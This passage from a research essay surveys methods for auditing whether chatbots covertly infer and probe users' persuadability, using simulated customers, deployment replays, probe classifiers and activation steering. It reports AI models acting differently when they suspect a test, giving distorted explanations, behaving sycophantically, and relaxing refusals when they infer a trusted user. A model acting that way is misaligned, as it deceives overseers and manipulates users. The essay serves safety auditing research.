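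### Unrealistic customers and suspicious models

An audit that uses simulated customers could miss probing that real people would face. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who carried out customer-service tasks. On a 100-point index of similarity to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. The simulators were too cooperative and tended to give all their information at once, which leaves a chatbot with little to ask.

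Making the simulators more lifelike can distort the traits they are meant to show. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, adjusted a model's internal activations to make it act more like a user. Its messages became more like real ones, but it exaggerated the behavior it had been told to show by an average of 17.9 percentage points compared with real users, and the adjustment could obscure individual profiles. A simulated customer meant to be mildly deferential might defer too much or not at all. Simulators are also less faithful for some demographic and dialect groups than for others, according to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), so a difference between matched groups could come from the simulator.

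*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) keeps the simulator and its settings the same for every chatbot, which makes the chatbots comparable but doesn't make the simulated customers realistic. Replaying real conversations is better where possible. Li and colleagues chose this method after their fully simulated players behaved differently from people. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative cues in simulated dialogues than in real ones.

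The chatbot may also suspect that a conversation is not ordinary use. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which followed an incident with an Anthropic model in a security test, distinguishes two kinds of suspicion. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in real use, because nothing seems to be at stake, while one that thinks someone is testing its conduct may behave better. An audit can therefore overstate or understate probing, depending on what the model suspects.

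*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a task alone can reveal to a model that it is being tested, if the task involves high stakes that models rarely meet in ordinary use. A conversation about phone plans is less likely to do this because the topic is ordinary and the stakes are low. Weilnhammer and colleagues found no case of a chatbot recognising their audit, but a model can suspect a test without writing that it does. Researchers could look for that suspicion in the model's activations.

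### What only the company can check

A company can avoid most of these problems by using its own records. In its *Deployment Simulation*, OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that models showed signs of suspecting a test 100 to 1,000 times more often in traditional alignment tests than in real use. In the replayed conversations, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use. The paper also reports that, for GPT-5.4, the replays correctly predicted whether a type of bad behavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, counting only types whose frequency changed by at least half. Predictions from a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time.

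Outsiders can imitate part of this with public conversations. OpenAI also regenerated the final replies in roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, to test how well such data could substitute for its private records. But the people in WildChat agreed to share their chats, so they may have avoided sensitive subjects, and older conversations may not reflect how people use chatbots now.

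Regenerating a single reply can show that a new model asks more personal questions than the old one, but not what it would do with the answers, because the user never saw the new questions. To find that out, the company would have to follow real conversations after release, along with what the memory feature stored and what the users later bought. Audits through a developer interface, like Weilnhammer and colleagues', leave out the consumer product's memory and standing instructions, even though memory would make probing most worthwhile.

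The company could also run a direct test. In a random half of conversations, it would hide from the chatbot the user's answers to questions unrelated to the task. It would do this only after the subject had changed, so that the chatbot didn't seem to ignore the user. If the chatbot sold less insurance in those conversations than in the other half, it had been using the answers to sell. This test would itself be an experiment on users, and the company would need to tell them about it.

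## Detecting inferences about the user inside the model

A replay test can show that a chatbot's insurance advice depends on what the customer said about other people's choices, but it can't show whether the model used those remarks to form an estimate of her. Asking the model is unreliable, since Williams and Carroll's therapy models gave distorted reasons for their advice after feedback training. Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for the estimate there.

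### Reading and steering activations

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe classifier is a simple classifier that learns to predict something from those numbers. (Despite the name, it doesn't probe the user. It sends no messages and only reads.) To build one for age, researchers run conversations with users of known age through the model, save the activations $h$ at one layer, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

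$$P(\text{older adult}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

matches the known ages. The language model itself stays unchanged. The researchers then test the classifier on conversations it hasn't seen.

The weights also define a direction. Moving the activations along $w$ raises the predicted probability that the user is an older adult. In steering, researchers add a multiple of that direction while the model is writing,

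$$h' = h + N w,$$

and check whether the reply changes. If the model starts suggesting retirement hobbies to a user whose messages are the same as before, the direction affects what it writes. An accurate probe classifier can't show this by itself, because a model may carry information that it never uses.

### A dashboard and its critic

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained probe classifiers to infer a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. One set of probes read the activations that followed an added prompt about the user and was right 94% to 98% of the time. Another set, which they used to steer the model, read the activations at the end of the user's message and was right 91% to 96% of the time.

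Their dashboard, TalkTuner, shows these estimates during the chat and lets users change them. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, even "Hi, how are you?" might move the age estimate from child to adolescent or adult, and mentioning a transistor radio might move it to older adult. In a study with 19 people, the estimates were right 78% of the time after six turns. If someone could train a probe classifier for persuadability, a similar display would make a covert estimate visible to the user.

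Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, examined how much of the published accuracy requires a language model. Garg trained ordinary classifiers on the same training conversations, which GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat had written by playing users with a given attribute. The classifiers used only counts of words, word pairs and short letter sequences.

| Attribute | Guessing the most common answer | Word counts, user's messages only | Probe classifier, after a prompt about the user | Probe classifier, end of user's message |
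|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 91% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 95% | 97% | 95% |

The word-count classifier did about as well as the probe classifiers. A model's activations have to carry information about the user's words, because the model can't reply without it. If the role-played older adults often mention grandchildren, a probe classifier can learn to associate "grandchildren" with "older adult", just as the word-count classifier does. The probe could reach 98% accuracy even if nothing in the model combined such words into an estimate of the user's age.

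A model that did form an accurate estimate would also produce a score of about 98%, so the score is hardly evidence either way. Garg therefore concludes that the published accuracies can't show whether the model represents its user's attributes.

What matters is how far a probe classifier gets beyond the words. Garg calls the accuracy available from simple features the floor and the best possible accuracy the ceiling, and calculates

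$$U = \frac{\text{probe classifier} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Word counts from the whole conversation reach 92% for gender. That leaves only eight points to gain, so a difference of one or two points changes $U$ a great deal.

The same analysis gives an example of better evidence. Earlier researchers had trained probe classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using comparisons of numbers, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. A classifier using only word counts scored 49% on the translations, no better than chance, while the probes scored 97%. The two sets of statements shared no useful wording, so the probes must have used more general information from inside the model. A study of users could similarly train probes on older people who mention pensions and test them on older people who mention transistor radios.

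Steering adds a different kind of evidence. When Chen and colleagues changed the model's activations, its advice changed too. Word counts can predict a user's age, but they can't explain that effect. It is less clear what the direction represents. It could mean "this user is older" or "this conversation is about things older people do", and adding either to the activations might bring up retirement.

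### Stereotypes that models act on but don't mention

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) avoids much of the wording problem by training its probe classifiers only on introductions, in which a user either stated an attribute, such as being 16, or gave no personal information. The classifiers were then tested on conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits that stereotypes link to a group. For example, a classifier trained on introductions in which users said they were Asian might be tested on a conversation in which the user had only asked about miso soup.

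The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and ran them on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When users who hadn't stated their race discussed stereotypically Asian topics, the probe classifier for Google's Gemma 2 labelled them Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1, the figures were 24.6% and zero.

The models rarely stated such inferences, even when users asked directly about an attribute. At most 2% of those answers named the stereotyped group. But when a user asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. Llama may have been continuing the theme of the conversation rather than using an estimate of the user's race, but in either case asking directly would not have revealed the effect.

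Steering worked well when the user had stated an identity and later talked about things associated with another group. The stated identity became the model's most likely answer in more than 77% of conversations. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed, and answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. A company that found an unwanted estimate of persuadability might therefore struggle to erase it by steering.

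*Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, a small study of Llama-3.2-3B, also found a gap between what a model encodes and what it reports. Some of the probe classifiers for age reached 95% accuracy, but the model overwhelmingly answered "child" when asked the user's age group. When another person took over the conversation unannounced, the classifier usually detected the new age within two turns. However, its training data were also GPT-3.5 role-plays, so it might have been responding to vocabulary.

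### Extracting a user vector

What a model infers about someone may be wrong, so the person's real age isn't the ideal thing to train on. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, used the model's own answers instead:

1. They show the model a conversation, ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, and record the probability it gives to each answer.
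2. They run the conversation again without the questions. A trained map compresses the activations at the last token into 128 numbers, the user vector.
3. A second copy of the model gets the questions but not the conversation. Another trained map adds the user vector to its activations.
4. Training adjusts the two maps until the second copy's answers match the first's.

The second copy gets all its information about a particular user from those 128 numbers. The researchers did this for 13 attributes in three models, using about 27,000 real conversations and 31,000 adversarial prompts. Editing the user vector changed 78% of Llama's answers about the user to the intended one. Steering the ordinary activations changed 21%, and adding a random vector of the same size changed 13%. The random comparison is essential because some models' answers change easily; in Qwen3-8B, random vectors changed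 27% of them. The edits were also not very precise, since in Llama they changed 37% of the answers about attributes they weren't meant to affect.

The 128 numbers could encode a picture of the user, or they could be a short summary of the conversation from which the second copy works out an answer only when asked. It is therefore more informative to test whether editing the model's estimate of the user changes its behaviour. When Holmov and colleagues shifted Llama's estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign, Llama refused 62% of a set of harmful requests instead of 98%. Editing its estimate of the user's gender had about as little effect as a random edit. But users with bad intentions also tend to send harmful requests, so the direction edited to change the intent estimate may partly encode how harmful the request is.

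Some of the 13 attributes are close to persuadability, such as whether the user trusts AI, wants the truth or confirmation, and prefers anecdotes or data. However, the directions for trusting, benign, conversational and error-tolerant users were nearly the same, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91, where 1 means identical. A probe classifier for "trusting" might therefore mostly detect that someone is being pleasant.

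The study also gives a reason to distrust classifiers trained on simulated customers. In Llama, probe classifiers trained on sentences that stated or strongly hinted at an attribute scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar sentences, but only 0.43 at recovering the model's answers about natural conversations. Training on natural conversations raised the second score to 0.70. Simulated customers who state their traits, such as always buying what other people buy, may therefore be poor training data for detecting how a model represents customers who don't state theirs.

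### Asking models what they assume

Models readily describe what a user seems to want, though they won't always name the user's race. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) asked models for their assumptions about users, including people seeking personal advice. "Seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the answers about personal matters. The researchers also had models score each user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, such as seeking emotional support, seeking information and being right.

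They then trained 63 linear probes, which work like probe classifiers but predict a score, on the activations of two Llama models. On average, the probes explained 64% of the variation in the scores for the 70-billion-parameter model and 50% for the 8-billion-parameter one. Steering towards assumptions such as "seeking emotional support" made the replies more validating, and steering away made them less so. Steering these assumptions hardly affected the replies' general quality, whereas steering directly against sycophancy could cut the quality score by more than half. The effects on factual sycophancy, such as agreeing with a wrong answer to a quiz question, were weak and inconsistent.

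This is better evidence that the directions affect sycophancy than that Llama holds these assumptions. Many of the scores came from GPT-4o and Gemini, and the larger Llama model's activations predicted those scores almost as well as its own. So the probes may have picked up features of the message that any competent reader would notice. Cheng and colleagues warn that the directions may capture correlated language or some other, unidentified cause.

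Their method could still be useful for studying feedback training. The susceptible users in Williams and Carroll's therapy experiment were seeking validation, so researchers could check whether training made the model's advice depend more strongly on the assumption that a user wants validation. They should ask the model about this assumption in a separate copy of the conversation, because asking before it replies to the user could make the reply more sycophantic.

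In all these studies, the researchers had to choose the traits in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that doesn't require this. It trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. Descriptions that lead to more accurate reconstructions receive a higher reward.

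The method helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, the descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the user's first language being Russian. That led the researchers to faulty training data in which the prompts had been translated but the replies had not. The descriptions can contain false details, so the researchers look for repeated themes and check them with other methods. An auditor who had planned to check only whether a model tracked users' deference could use such descriptions to notice that it was tracking their loneliness, for example.

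Most of the studies above used fairly small models, but larger ones also behave differently depending on who they infer the user is. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that models including Claude Sonnet 5 can be less suspicious of potentially harmful requests when they infer that the user is a particular well-known AI researcher.

### Has anyone read persuadability?

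No published study appears to have read persuadability, as a lasting trait, from a model's activations. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) came closest in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*. They trained probe classifiers on Llama-3.2-3B to recognise the target's personality, the type of appeal and whether persuasion had succeeded. They used about 100 conversations per category, written by GPT-4o, for training, and then tested the classifiers on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

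The classifier for success worked best around turns 8 to 12, when people usually said whether they would donate, and much worse over the first seven turns. It was therefore mostly detecting decisions that people had just stated. It also misclassified a friendly "Have a nice day!" as a sign of success. Llama was processing transcripts of conversations between other people, so the result doesn't show that a chatbot keeps an estimate of its own success while persuading someone.

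One result looks more like an early estimate of how persuadable someone is. By turns 3 to 5, low estimated agreeableness or high estimated neuroticism identified many of the people who wouldn't be persuaded, with few false alarms. The opposite traits didn't identify the people who were persuaded. But most of the original conversations had ended in successful persuasion, so Jaipersaud and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write additional unsuccessful ones, and the classifiers may have partly detected the difference between human and machine writing.

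A proper study would first need a measure of persuadability that doesn't come from the conversation being read. Researchers could measure how far each person's opinions move in response to several appeals on other topics, then use the result as the label for a chat about phone plans. They would also need several controls:

- A word-count classifier trained on the same messages, to set the floor.
- Tests on new topics and new people. If the classifier succeeds with random labels on further chats by the same people, it is recognising their writing style.
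- Pairs of people who sound equally friendly and agree equally often, but whose opinions later move by different amounts.
- Steering with random vectors and with unrelated traits, judged by which appeal the chatbot chooses rather than by what it says about the user.

The scores would probably look unimpressive even if the model did hold an estimate. By the earlier calculation, even an ideal reader of seven weak chat replies would put only about 69% of people on the correct side of the average. Suppose a classifier based on word counts scored 60% and a probe classifier scored 66%. With the ceiling at 100%, $U$ would be 0.15. With the ceiling at 69%, it would be 0.67, meaning the probe achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over word counts. Distinguishing 66% from 60% would take about 1,000 people for each classifier, or fewer if both were tested on the same people's chats.

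### From an estimate to a question

Even a well-controlled estimate of persuadability would show only that the model infers the trait, which it could do passively, as with the users who asked about miso soup. To detect probing, researchers have to connect the estimate to how the model chooses its questions, and the model's uncertainty is the most useful thing to examine.

In the earlier example, the customer's reply to the remark about most people choosing unlimited was worth 0.12 bits when she was equally likely to be deferential or not. If the chatbot is already 95% sure of her type, the same reply is worth only 0.02 or 0.03 bits, depending on which type it believes she is. A chatbot that probes should therefore ask revealing questions most often when its estimate of the probability that she is deferential is near 50%, and seldom when it is near 0% or 100%. A chatbot that only tailors its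 messages should instead mention other customers more often as that estimate rises.

A correlation between uncertainty and questions would be misleading, because a model has the least information about a user at the start of a conversation, when any good assistant asks questions. Researchers would have to compare conversations at the same turn, with the same uncertainty about which plan is right. A probe classifier's reading of 50% can also mean that the classifier works badly or that the model has no estimate.

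Steering avoids much of this problem. Researchers could make three copies of each conversation in which the estimate is near 50%, steering one towards "deferential", one towards "independent" and one in a random direction. If the chatbot was asking questions to learn the trait, *both* of the first two copies should ask fewer revealing questions than the third. Neplenbroek and colleagues succeeded in steering towards a definite trait, which is all this test requires, but not towards "no information".

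Like the transcript audit, this test would need a trial run on a chatbot known to probe its users. Wan and colleagues' teacher models would be suitable, since making one "certain" of the student's learning style should lead it to ask fewer questions about that style.
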